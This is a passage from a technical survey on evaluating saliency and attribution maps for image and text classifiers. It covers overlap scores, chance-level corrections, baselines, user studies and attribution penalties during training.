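At $r = 0.8$, this is 0.7. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, but gradient saliency did so only for images that contained the watermark. Neither followed the decline for the other alterations. The bound describes how much a region contributes to accuracy over the whole dataset, so a map for a single image could fall below it without being wrong.

The same procedure works for text, where it can make the label depend on words no annotator would mark. In one set of beer reviews, only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. A network learned to predict the label with more than 97% accuracy. Many researchers treat attention weights as a measure of importance, but only 8.6% of this network's total attention weight was on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

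Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training a similar model that must use a known feature, such as a watermark, and checking that the attribution method finds it. This test is more informative than a high overlap score on ordinary photographs, though a method that finds watermarks may still miss other kinds of evidence.

### Features that help without predicting the label

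So far, a region has counted as relevant if the model uses it. Some researchers also require the region to be associated with the label. The two definitions differ for suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label on their own but help a model remove noise from other inputs.

Suppose the quantity to predict is $z$, and the model has two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

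Here $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to $z$. In a photograph, $z$ might be the colour of an object, $d$ the lighting, $x_1$ a pixel on the object and $x_2$ a pixel in the background. The best linear model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model always predicts $z$ exactly, but this requires the background pixel $x_2$, which carries no information about $z$ by itself. If $z$ and $d$ have equal variance, the best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone leaves half of the variance in $z$ unexplained.

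When $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The derivatives are 1 and −1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 3.

| Method | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ | Share on $x_2$, using absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 4 | −3 | 0.43 |

If annotators mark only the object, mass accuracy is 0.50 for gradient saliency and 0.57 for occlusion. Keeping only positive values makes the occlusion score depend on the lighting. At $d = 3$ the background pixel disappears from the map and mass accuracy rises to 1.00. At $d = -3$ the object pixel's value is −2 and the background pixel's is 3, so the background pixel gets all the attribution and mass accuracy is 0.

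The share of attribution on the suppressor can be arbitrarily close to 100%. If the background pixel records the lighting at a tenth of its strength, so that $x_2 = 0.1d$, the best model is $x_1 - 10x_2$, and gradient saliency puts 91% on $x_2$.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, regard this as an error. Under their rule, a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, or if the experimenters built one in. They draw on earlier work by Haufe, Wilming and others, who favour activation patterns. These patterns describe how each input varies with the model's output. In the example, $x_1$ has a positive covariance with the output and $x_2$ has none, so the pattern contains only the object pixel.

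Clark and colleagues studied this problem in images by generating sets of 40,000 pictures in which a network must distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a network can use pixels beside a shape to remove noise from the pixels on it, but the masks mark only the shapes. They tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of network, and popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. Maps also differed greatly between networks trained on the same task. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues this work with the same images and with brain scans containing artificial lesions.

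Zhou and colleagues start from the opposite requirement, that a map should cover all the features the model uses. By that standard, leaving out $x_2$ would be the error. Changing the background pixel by 5 would change the prediction by 5, but a map without that pixel would not show this dependence.

Which view is right depends on the purpose of the map. A region that only measures scanner noise should not appear in a map for a neuroscientist who wants to know which brain regions carry information about a disease, but it should appear in one for an engineer who wants to know what could make a classifier fail. For judging faithfulness, the engineer's view is better, so a low score on smoothed backgrounds is not necessarily a fault in the map. Independent noise is a cleaner test because background pixels then carry no information about the noise on the shape, and the best model ignores them.

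Suppressors also complicate the search for shortcuts, because changing either one in the input changes the prediction. Researchers can distinguish them by checking whether the feature is associated with the label in the training data. The coloured patches in the skin-cancer archive are associated with the label because they appear only beside benign lesions, while a pure suppressor would be about equally common in both classes.

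### Does a better score mean a more useful map?

People might benefit from maps that match their expectations even if the maps are not faithful. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users. Each participant saw a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score.

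The overlap between these heatmaps and boxes around the objects barely predicted how often people were right. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game, so each accounted for about 5% of the variation. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Another group saw maps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Their accuracy on ImageNet was 72.1%, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for people who saw no map. People who saw three similar training images reached 76.1%.

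This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because people can often check a label just by looking at the photograph. The correlations also cover only photographs that the network classified correctly, and they compare images within a method, so they do not show whether a method with a higher average score would help people more.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave 1,150 participants a task that depends more on understanding the model. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without maps. The usefulness score below is the accuracy of participants who had studied maps relative to those who hadn't, so 1 means no benefit.

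| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Maps helped most with the husky and wolf classifier, which relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A mask around the animal would have penalised any map that accurately showed this reliance. Maps from a program that ignored the classifier scored 0.95, so they did not help people predict its behaviour.

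Whether occlusion or gradient saliency helped more also depended on the task. Occlusion helped significantly with the huskies and wolves but not with the leaves, and gradient saliency did the reverse. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for, which is a problem when two species have similar ears. An overlap score has the same limitation because it measures only location.

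The study tested whether a faithfulness score based on deleting the highest-valued pixels predicts usefulness, and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. It did not test overlap scores. The attribution methods also differ in smoothness and complexity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for those differences. They showed 200 participants jagged curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random movements. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature. The researchers took a heatmap meant to show the feature's location and shifted it sideways to vary how much of it covered the feature. They call this amount of coverage correctness, but it is also an overlap score, measured against a region that determines the AI's answer by construction.

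After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves. The values in the IoU column apply when the highlighted region and the feature are the same size.

| Share of the highlighted region on the feature | IoU | Accuracy at predicting the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy was significantly lower with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with the perfect (100%) heatmap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Researchers often count a map as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5, but at an IoU of about 0.54, participants did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

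Even among participants shown a perfect heatmap, only 14 of 51 could name the peak or valley as the feature the AI used. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to notice what distinguished the classes.

Together, the studies give little reason to value overlap with an object's outline for its own sake, but overlap with the evidence that determines the answer can matter a great deal, at least when people can't solve the task by looking.

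### Checking that the model uses the marked region

Defenders of overlap scores can accept most of this and design better tests. One approach is to leave nothing useful outside the mask, as Arras and colleagues did with plain grey scenes, but such scenes are unrealistic. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar replaced SMERF's black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores generally fell, and in the worst cases every method scored far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. Results on plain backgrounds therefore probably overstate how well the methods work on realistic images.

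Planted features, such as Casper and colleagues' patches, allow tests on more natural images. Corrupting the original labels ensures that a network needs the planted features to be accurate.

For ordinary images with existing masks, researchers can cover the marked region and record the class score, then cover everything else instead:

| Covering only the region | Covering only the surroundings | Likely meaning |
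|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score holds | The model relies on the region, and an accurate map should overlap with it |
| Score holds | Score falls | The model relies on the surroundings, and an accurate map should score low |
| Score falls | Score falls | The model needs both, or the filler itself disturbs it |
| Score holds | Score holds | Either is enough, and the mask does not settle where the attribution belongs |

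An overlap score fairly measures a map's quality only for images in the first row. Researchers could report the score for those images alone, along with the share of all images that fall in that row. For the brain scans, the same check might show whether the network uses the tissue around gliomas.

However, this filter would favour occlusion in a comparison with gradient saliency. Covering the marked region is itself occlusion, with a window in the shape of the mask, so the filter selects images on which a form of occlusion already agrees with the mask. Researchers could reduce this bias by editing the region differently, for example by swapping in an object of another class or filling the region with realistic content instead of the filler that the occlusion method uses.

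### Scoring the model instead of the method

Another response is to use the overlap score to evaluate models instead of attribution methods. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) compares models using a single attribution method. A low score then suggests that the model relies on something people did not expect.

Two networks were trained on handwritten digits with a coloured box added to the corner. The colour revealed the digit in the first network's training set and was random in the second's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on test images with informative colours, but the first fell to 46% when the colours were random. Gradient saliency distinguished the networks without the random-colour test images. Its highest-valued pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network and 69.9% for the second.

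A more realistic test used two networks trained to recognise smiles in photographs of faces. One learned from data in which smiling people mostly had black hair, and the other from balanced data. Both were more than 90% accurate on images with the same hair-colour bias. The Grad-CAM map peaked on the mouth in none of the images for the biased network and in 26.3% for the network trained on balanced data.

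Without a second network for comparison, 26.3% would be hard to interpret. It could reflect bias, or the network could be using the cheeks and eyes, which also reveal a smile. Bang and colleagues found a similar spread among three networks trained on balanced data, all with 92% to 93% accuracy. Grad-CAM peaked on the mouth in 84% of images for one, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose maps more often peaked on the nose. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate further, for example by editing the mouth and the hair, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

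Overlap scores are comparable only when they come from the same attribution method. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient saliency across 195 ImageNet models, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM across the 150 of those models that have convolutional layers. Comparing architectures is also unsafe, because gradient maps of vision transformers often consist of rectangular patches, which affects their overlap with the boxes.

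This use of the score also assumes that the attribution method responds to what the model has learned. In the brain-scan study, LayerCAM produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the classifying layer. The working and randomised classifiers would therefore have looked about equally well aligned with the radiologists' masks.

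## Ranking attribution methods by their scores

A mass accuracy of 0.40 is a good result if the mask covers 8% of the image and a poor one if it covers half. A ranking of attribution methods can also reflect luck, a tendency to highlight the middle of the image, or unequal tuning. These problems remain even when an experiment has shown that the network relies on the marked region.

### Chance levels

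Let $p$ be the share of the image that the mask covers. On average, a map of random pixel values gets roughly these scores:

| Score | Chance level | 64-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | $p$ | 0.082 |
| Rank accuracy | $p$ | 0.082 |
| Pointing game | $p$ | 0.082 |
| IoU, highlighting as many pixels as the mask has | $p/(2-p)$ | 0.043 |
| Wrong-reason score | The share of the image that the map highlights | Depends on the threshold |

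The patch has 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels. The IoU level is $p/(2-p)$, which is the earlier formula with the chance rank accuracy $p$ in place of $q$. For the wrong-reason score, a map that highlights a random fifth of the image will highlight about a fifth of a patch of any size.

If $s$ is the score and $c$ its chance level, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between annotators in the same way. For the 64-pixel patch, a mass accuracy of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.082)/(1 − 0.082), or 0.35. For a mask that covers half the image, 0.60 becomes only 0.20. Since $p$ differs between images, the correction belongs before the averaging.

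The brain-scan study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead divides mass accuracy by its chance level, $p$, and calls the result lift. Lift and the corrected score can rank two datasets in opposite orders. The study's own method had a median lift of 2.31 on brain scans and 1.71 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. Its median mass accuracies were 0.048 and 0.783. An image with its dataset's median lift and median mass accuracy would have a corrected score of about 0.03 for the scans and 0.60 for the photographs. Lift can't exceed $1/p$, so it has little room to rise when objects are large. It is useful for checking whether a map carries any information, while the corrected score shows how far the map is from perfect.

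Chance levels can also help identify a method that isn't working properly. XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a median lift of only 0.65 on the brain scans. Its formula assumes that units never have negative activity, but the units in this network can.

These chance levels are too low for smooth maps. Suppose a map highlights a random 64-pixel square and the patch is also placed at random, with both fully inside the image. The average rank accuracy is then 0.12 instead of 0.082, because squares that can't cross the border tend towards the middle. Scoring each map against the mask of a different image corrects for this, since it gives a chance level for maps with exactly the same smoothness and bias towards the centre.

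### Baselines that ignore the model

Random maps are a weak baseline, so a serious comparison needs baselines that look more like real attribution maps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2022) compared 14 attribution methods with random maps on eight datasets. On the two datasets with the smallest images, most methods did significantly better than random on nearly every score.

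One baseline is a blob in the middle of the image. The boxes in the VOC photographs cover 44% of the image on average. If such a box is square and centred, a centred square blob half as wide as the image lies entirely inside it and has a mass accuracy of 1.00. If the box moves sideways by 15% of the image's width, the blob still scores 0.87. Grad-CAM's median on these photographs was 0.71. Without comparing it to a blob, we can't tell how much of that score reflects the network's evidence rather than photographers' tendency to centre their subjects.

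An edge detector is a stronger baseline for images whose marked region has sharp outlines. In the experiments with planted patches, it matched or beat most of the 16 attribution methods.

The remaining baseline is the attribution method's own score on a network with randomised weights. If a method scores 0.60 with the trained network and 0.55 with the randomised one, most of its score does not depend on what the network learned. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the maps directly rather than their scores. After they randomised only the classifying layer, the maps of Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main pattern in a layer's activity, had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the originals. The test is better at ruling out methods than at ranking them, because when the researchers randomised deeper layers as well, results varied too much between random draws to rank the methods that do depend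 on the model.

Failing a randomisation test may not be enough to disqualify a method. Arras and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation had failed earlier randomisation tests that gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, yet it outscored both on CLEVR-XAI. They suspect that randomised networks are too far removed from the prediction that the map is supposed to explain. Their results partly support this. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its attribution on objects of any kind and 58% on the object in the question, so about four fifths of the attribution on objects was on the right one. Spreading attribution evenly over all the objects would put about a sixth there, so on this network at least, Guided Backpropagation was doing more than finding edges.

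### Choosing settings on separate masks

Researchers can avoid tuning methods on the masks used for scoring by splitting the images into two sets. They choose every method's settings on one set, fix them, and calculate the scores on the other. Related examples should stay in the same set, such as the about four simple questions that share each scene in CLEVR-XAI.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the settings of their own method on 744 brain scans and reported results for 859 others. Using separate scans avoids inflating the score, but the comparison was still unequal because their method could combine layers, while all eight existing methods used only the deepest convolutional layer. They acknowledge that LayerCAM was meant for shallower layers too. Their method had the highest pointing game score, 43.3% compared with LayerCAM's 30.7%, but it scored only 25.8% when they restricted it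 to the deepest layer. A fairer test would give every method the same number of settings to try on the same tuning images.

### Comparing methods on the same images

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two types of image network, argues that inconsistent fill values, datasets and thresholds make such comparisons impossible. Running all the methods on the same images also gives more precise estimates of the differences between them, because some images are hard for every method.

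Let $d$ be the difference between two methods' scores on one image, $\bar d$ its average over $n$ images and $s_d$ its standard deviation. An approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and $r$ is the correlation between them. On CLEVR-XAI, the mass accuracy of gradient saliency had a standard deviation of 0.35 and that of Integrated Gradients 0.27. With 100 questions, the interval would be ±0.09 if the scores were unrelated and ±0.06 if their correlation were 0.5. With all 39,000 or so correctly answered questions it shrinks to about ±0.003, so the gap of 0.22 between the two averages can't be luck. The large standard deviations still matter to someone who looks at a single map, because the method with the better average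 will often have the worse map. For questions that share a scene, the interval should come from resampling whole scenes, since the questions aren't independent.

A method can also have a higher average score without scoring better on most images. On the brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had a higher average IoU than LayerCAM (15.4% against 14.7%), but it scored better on only 44% of the scans. The difference was not significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.87), which uses the sizes of the paired differences only to rank them, so the researchers claim only parity. Their table for the brain scans has 27 such tests. Even if no two methods differed, one or two of these would fall below the 0.05 threshold by chance, so they applied a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

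Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting the share of images on which one method scores better than the other. They compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over many reference images and takes much longer to run. DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but DeepLIFT scored better on most images of handwritten digits. So a ranking from one dataset may not hold for another.

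### Results by mask size

Arras and colleagues scored the questions about large, mostly unobstructed objects separately. These objects cover more than 1,000 pixels, over twice the average.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all objects | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy, all objects | Rank accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
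| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Integrated Gradients leads gradient saliency by 0.22 in mass accuracy over all objects but trails it by 0.02 on large ones. Between the two groups, the score of gradient saliency rises by 0.33, while the chance level rises only from about 0.03 to between 0.06 and 0.12, too little to explain the change. The network's confidence also explains little of it, because gradient saliency scored only 0.51 on the questions that the network answered with near certainty. In rank accuracy, Integrated Gradients leads in both groups.

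The lead of 0.02 is also small. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing that lead from zero would take nearly 600 questions. It is safer to conclude that the methods show no clear difference on large objects than that gradient saliency is better on them.

A second mask helps explain the original gap. When Arras and colleagues counted attribution on any object in the scene, Integrated Gradients scored 0.97 and gradient saliency 0.66. Dividing the single-object scores by these gives 0.73 and 0.74, so of the attribution that reached any object, the two methods put about the same share on the right one. Nearly all of Integrated Gradients' lead came from keeping attribution off the grey background, which its grey baseline image does almost automatically.

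For methods with coarse maps, it is natural to group masks by their size relative to the grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that unless a target covers about four cells, a map's peak can miss it just because of how the target lines up with the grid. In their VOC results, adding a finer layer stopped improving mass accuracy and IoU once objects reached a size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. A 64-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image covers exactly four cells of a 7 by 7 grid, which puts it at the limit of what Grad-CAM can resolve.

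The ranking by IoU also changed with object size. Over all VOC photographs, the proposed method scored 26.1% and Grad-CAM++ scored 42.8%. For objects covering less than 10% of the image, the proposed method ranked first with 33.3%. This held when the highlighted region included everything above 0.3 or 0.5 of the map's maximum, but not at 0.7.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) tests attribution methods on medical images and finds that the choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. It proposes averaging IoU over the whole range of thresholds. This avoids having to choose a single threshold, but if the thresholds are values of the map, squaring the map still changes the result. The paper also finds that Grad-CAM's score is 269% higher for large lesions than for small ones.

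### Whether evaluation scores agree

If several scores put the methods in the same order, the ranking depends less on any one score. Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested this agreement on a large scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, using a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 methods to images, 3D volumes and point clouds, producing 326,790 maps, and calculated 378,000 scores with 20 metrics. The metrics cover faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and simplicity of the map, but not overlap with a mask.

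The faithfulness metrics often ranked the methods differently. For ResNet-50, to which 14 of the methods apply, a method's rank had an average standard deviation of 3.35 places across the metrics. Random ranks would give about 4.0.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank significantly more than random ranks would. The faithfulness metrics did so for gradient saliency in 67% of the combinations of image dataset and network, but for occlusion in none. A study that uses only one or two faithfulness metrics could therefore rank occlusion almost anywhere. To reduce this risk, the benchmark takes the median score for each metric, ranks the methods, and then averages the ranks.

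Other studies found similar disagreement. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, two of the faithfulness metrics did not correlate with the others and could not reliably separate the methods. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared soft overlap scores, which use the map's graded values, with hard ones, which use a thresholded map. On brain scans and synthetic 3D images, the two versions agreed only moderately about which kind of mask each attribution method matched best. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites work by Duan and others in which the ranking of eight methods varied markedly with the network, the dataset and the evaluation settings.

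Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient saliency and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so we would expect their maps to differ. They recommend checking that two methods explain the same output with the same baseline before interpreting a difference between their maps.

A metric can rank attribution methods consistently and still rank them wrongly. Gevaert and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for an identical order on every image and 0 for random orders. The most consistent metric was an overlap score that pastes in a patch designed to change the network's prediction, then calculates the IoU between the patch and an equal number of the map's top pixels. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did best on it. Both produce coarse, blocky maps, which suit a compact patch, so the consistency could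 partly come from the shape of the maps.

Fake attribution methods can test the metrics directly. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked three fakes (random values, an edge detector and a centred blob) alongside nine real methods. They used 14 metrics, 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 smaller images. A good faithfulness metric should rank all three fakes near the bottom, but none did so consistently. One metric ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset, and two others ranked random maps well with ResNet-50.

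Each family of metrics also has its own weakness. The blob never changes, so it did very well on two of the three stability metrics. Random maps did well on the test of whether a map changes after the network is randomised, because they change every time. For some faithfulness metrics, changing the colour that replaces deleted pixels reversed the order of about 40% of method pairs.

Stassin and colleagues did not include overlap scores, but anyone who has masks can run the same test on these scores. If the blob ranks above several real methods, the images are too centred for the score to be useful.

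*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) offers a more systematic test through a software library called MetaQuantus. It checks whether a metric is resilient to noise and whether it reacts to randomness. For an overlap score, the ranking should hold after an invisible change to the image, and scores should fall clearly after a major disruption to the network. These checks don't require knowing the correct map, but a metric could pass both and still measure the wrong thing.

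### A ranking that disappears

Suppose a study of 100 photographs reports a mass accuracy of 0.46 for occlusion and 0.40 for gradient saliency. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the 95% interval for occlusion's lead runs from 0.01 to 0.11. The study concludes that occlusion is better.

The researchers had tried five window sizes and kept the one that scored best on these photographs. When they choose the window on 100 other photographs instead, occlusion scores 0.43. Its lead is now 0.03, and with the same standard deviation the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08. Adding the baselines and dividing the images by mask size gives this table:

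| | 50 small masks | 50 large masks | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Centred blob | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Chance level | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Occlusion beats gradient saliency only on the large masks. The gap of 0.12 is too large to be luck, but the blob, which doesn't use the network, beats occlusion by another 0.12. Occlusion may have scored higher than gradient saliency simply because its smooth maps resemble the blob. On the small masks, both methods beat the blob and gradient saliency is slightly ahead, although 50 images are too few to be sure. The study therefore no longer supports a ranking, and a follow-up would need more images with small masks, or planted features away from the centre.

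### What to report

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) identified five recurring problems across eleven surveys of the field. Researchers introduce metrics without stating what property they measure, give results without the conditions under which they hold, seldom test how sensitive a metric is to its settings, rarely discuss disagreements between metrics, and don't always release code. For a ranking based on overlap scores, a report should include:

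- The evidence that the network relies on the marked region, and the number of images left out because it does not.
- The exact formula for each score, with the treatment of signs, colour channels and thresholds.
- The distribution of mask sizes, and the chance level next to every score.
- The scores of a random map, a centred blob, an edge detector and each method applied to a randomised network.
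- Every setting that the researchers tried for each method, and which images they used to choose among them.
- The paired difference between methods with its interval, the share of images that each method wins, and the number of comparisons.
- Results by mask size, with the number of images in each group.
- At least two overlap scores, including any that give a different order.
- The code, the masks and the score of every image, so that others can repeat the comparison with a different baseline or grouping.

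## Checking models trained to ignore marked features

If a network relies on a coloured patch, researchers can try to correct this by penalising attribution inside masks that mark the patch during training. But this penalty directly lowers the overlap score, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the patch.

### How the penalty works

Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in the irrelevant region, and later versions penalise Grad-CAM or other kinds of attribution instead. The training loss then has this general form:

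$$L = \sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_i \left(I_{ni}\,a_{ni}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on training image $n$ with label $y_n$, $a_{ni}$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in that image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A network can lower this penalty by ignoring the patch, but it can also keep using the patch in a way that the gradient doesn't register. Let $t$ be the visibility of the patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose the patch adds this amount to the score for "benign":

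$$h(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

The derivative is $6t(1-t)$, which is zero at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. If every training image has either a full patch or none, both the penalty and the gradient-based wrong-reason score are zero. Yet removing the patch lowers the benign score by 1. Occlusion would detect this drop if the fill looked like plain skin.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

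### Scores before and after training

Friedrich and colleagues compared several ways of correcting a network on Decoy-MNIST, whose corner squares reveal the digit only in the training images. One method was the gradient penalty, and another added copies of the training images with the square randomised, without penalising attribution.

| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Randomised copies |
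|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-reason score, input gradients | 23% | 0% | 7% |
| Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | 39% | 13% | 15% |
| Wrong-reason score, LIME | 60% | 32% | 37% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Accuracy is the best evidence that the network learned to ignore the square. With the penalty, it reached 98.8%, the same as a network trained on digits without squares, so the square no longer lowered its accuracy. The overlap score of 0% adds little, because the penalty targets the gradients used to compute it.

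Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, take the remaining scores of 13% and 32% as a sign that the network still relies on the square. But these may be roughly the scores that Grad-CAM and LIME give to a square the network ignores, since the network trained on randomised copies (last column) was just as accurate and got similar scores from both methods. Accuracy can't fully settle whether a network ignores the square, because the square could still shift the output without changing the predicted digit.

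The same paper also scored the networks with Integrated Gradients, and the overlap score fell from 41% to 0% after the gradient penalty. Integrated Gradients also uses derivatives, so it is a less independent check than LIME. Penalising gradients and Grad-CAM together lowered the Grad-CAM score to 3%, but the LIME score was still 30%. Adding a method to the penalty also means that it can no longer be used to check the result.

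Results on clothing images with the same kind of square show that a penalised score can be misleading. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty had a Grad-CAM score of only 5%, compared with 24% for the one trained with the gradient penalty, but it was less accurate on the test images (78.6% against 89.4%). It was also less accurate on its training images, so the Grad-CAM penalty may have harmed learning in general.

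On skin images, the gradient penalty cut the overlap score for input gradients from 33% to 17%. LIME's score fell only from 64% to 59%, and accuracy on images without patches did not improve (88.4% before, 88.1% after). Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved the explanations, but the scores don't show that the network relies less on patches.

Their supplement gives some reason to doubt that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on patches. It reports accuracy on two test sets with the same malignant images, one with patches in the benign images and one without. The accuracy gap between the sets grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points after the penalty, although less reliance on patches should have narrowed it. The gap doesn't prove reliance, because the images with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons. The network may also have learned another shortcut, since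 one of its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the photograph's dark corners, which nobody had marked. Pasting patches into malignant images would have tested reliance on them more directly.

### When all the gradients are small

The penalty depends on the absolute size of the gradients. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 0.001 leaves the predicted classes unchanged but cuts the squared penalty by a factor of a million. The loss term for wrong answers counteracts this, because smaller scores make the network less confident, but a heavy penalty can still make the network less sensitive to every feature, marked or not.

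Heo and colleagues looked for this effect with two measures. If $g_n$ is the gradient for image $n$ and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, they are

$$s_1 = \operatorname{median}_n \lVert I_n \odot g_n\rVert, \qquad s_2 = \operatorname{median}_n \frac{\lVert I_n \odot g_n\rVert}{\lVert (1-I_n) \odot g_n\rVert}$$

The absolute measure $s_1$ is the size of the gradient on the marked pixels, and the relative measure $s_2$ is $s_1$ divided by the size of the gradient on the rest of the image. Heo and colleagues applied both to their version of Decoy-MNIST, in which a colour that reveals the label fills half of the image. They compared the gradient penalty with interval bound propagation, which lets the marked pixels vary within a range, calculates bounds on the network's outputs, and trains the network to be right even in the worst case within those bounds.

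| Training | Absolute measure | Relative measure | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |

The gradient penalty scores almost 3,000 times better than interval bounds on the absolute measure but about five times worse on the relative one. Dividing the absolute measure by the relative one gives a rough gradient size for the half with the digit of 0.009 for the gradient penalty and 134 for interval bounds. The penalty therefore suppressed the network's response to both the digit and the colour, while interval bounds kept the response to the digit but left a sizeable response to the colour. Training with both methods made both measures low and raised accuracy on the worst digit to 95.0%.

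Mass accuracy and the wrong-reason score don't depend on a map's overall scale, so small gradients alone would not improve them. But both scores would still fail to detect a dependence like $h(t)$.

### Between the training images

A gradient describes only how the network responds to tiny changes around one image. Heo and colleagues illustrated this limit with a small network that had two input features and was supposed to ignore the second. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the second feature's axis near every training point but curved in between, so moving a point along that axis could still change its class.

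The boundary became straight only when they also penalised large weights heavily, which makes the whole function smoother. They proved a related result for Gaussian process regression, a method that infers a smooth function from data. Even if the derivative for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the function can still change with that feature, and the change is small only if the function is very smooth. That much smoothing can also prevent a model from learning enough from the relevant features.

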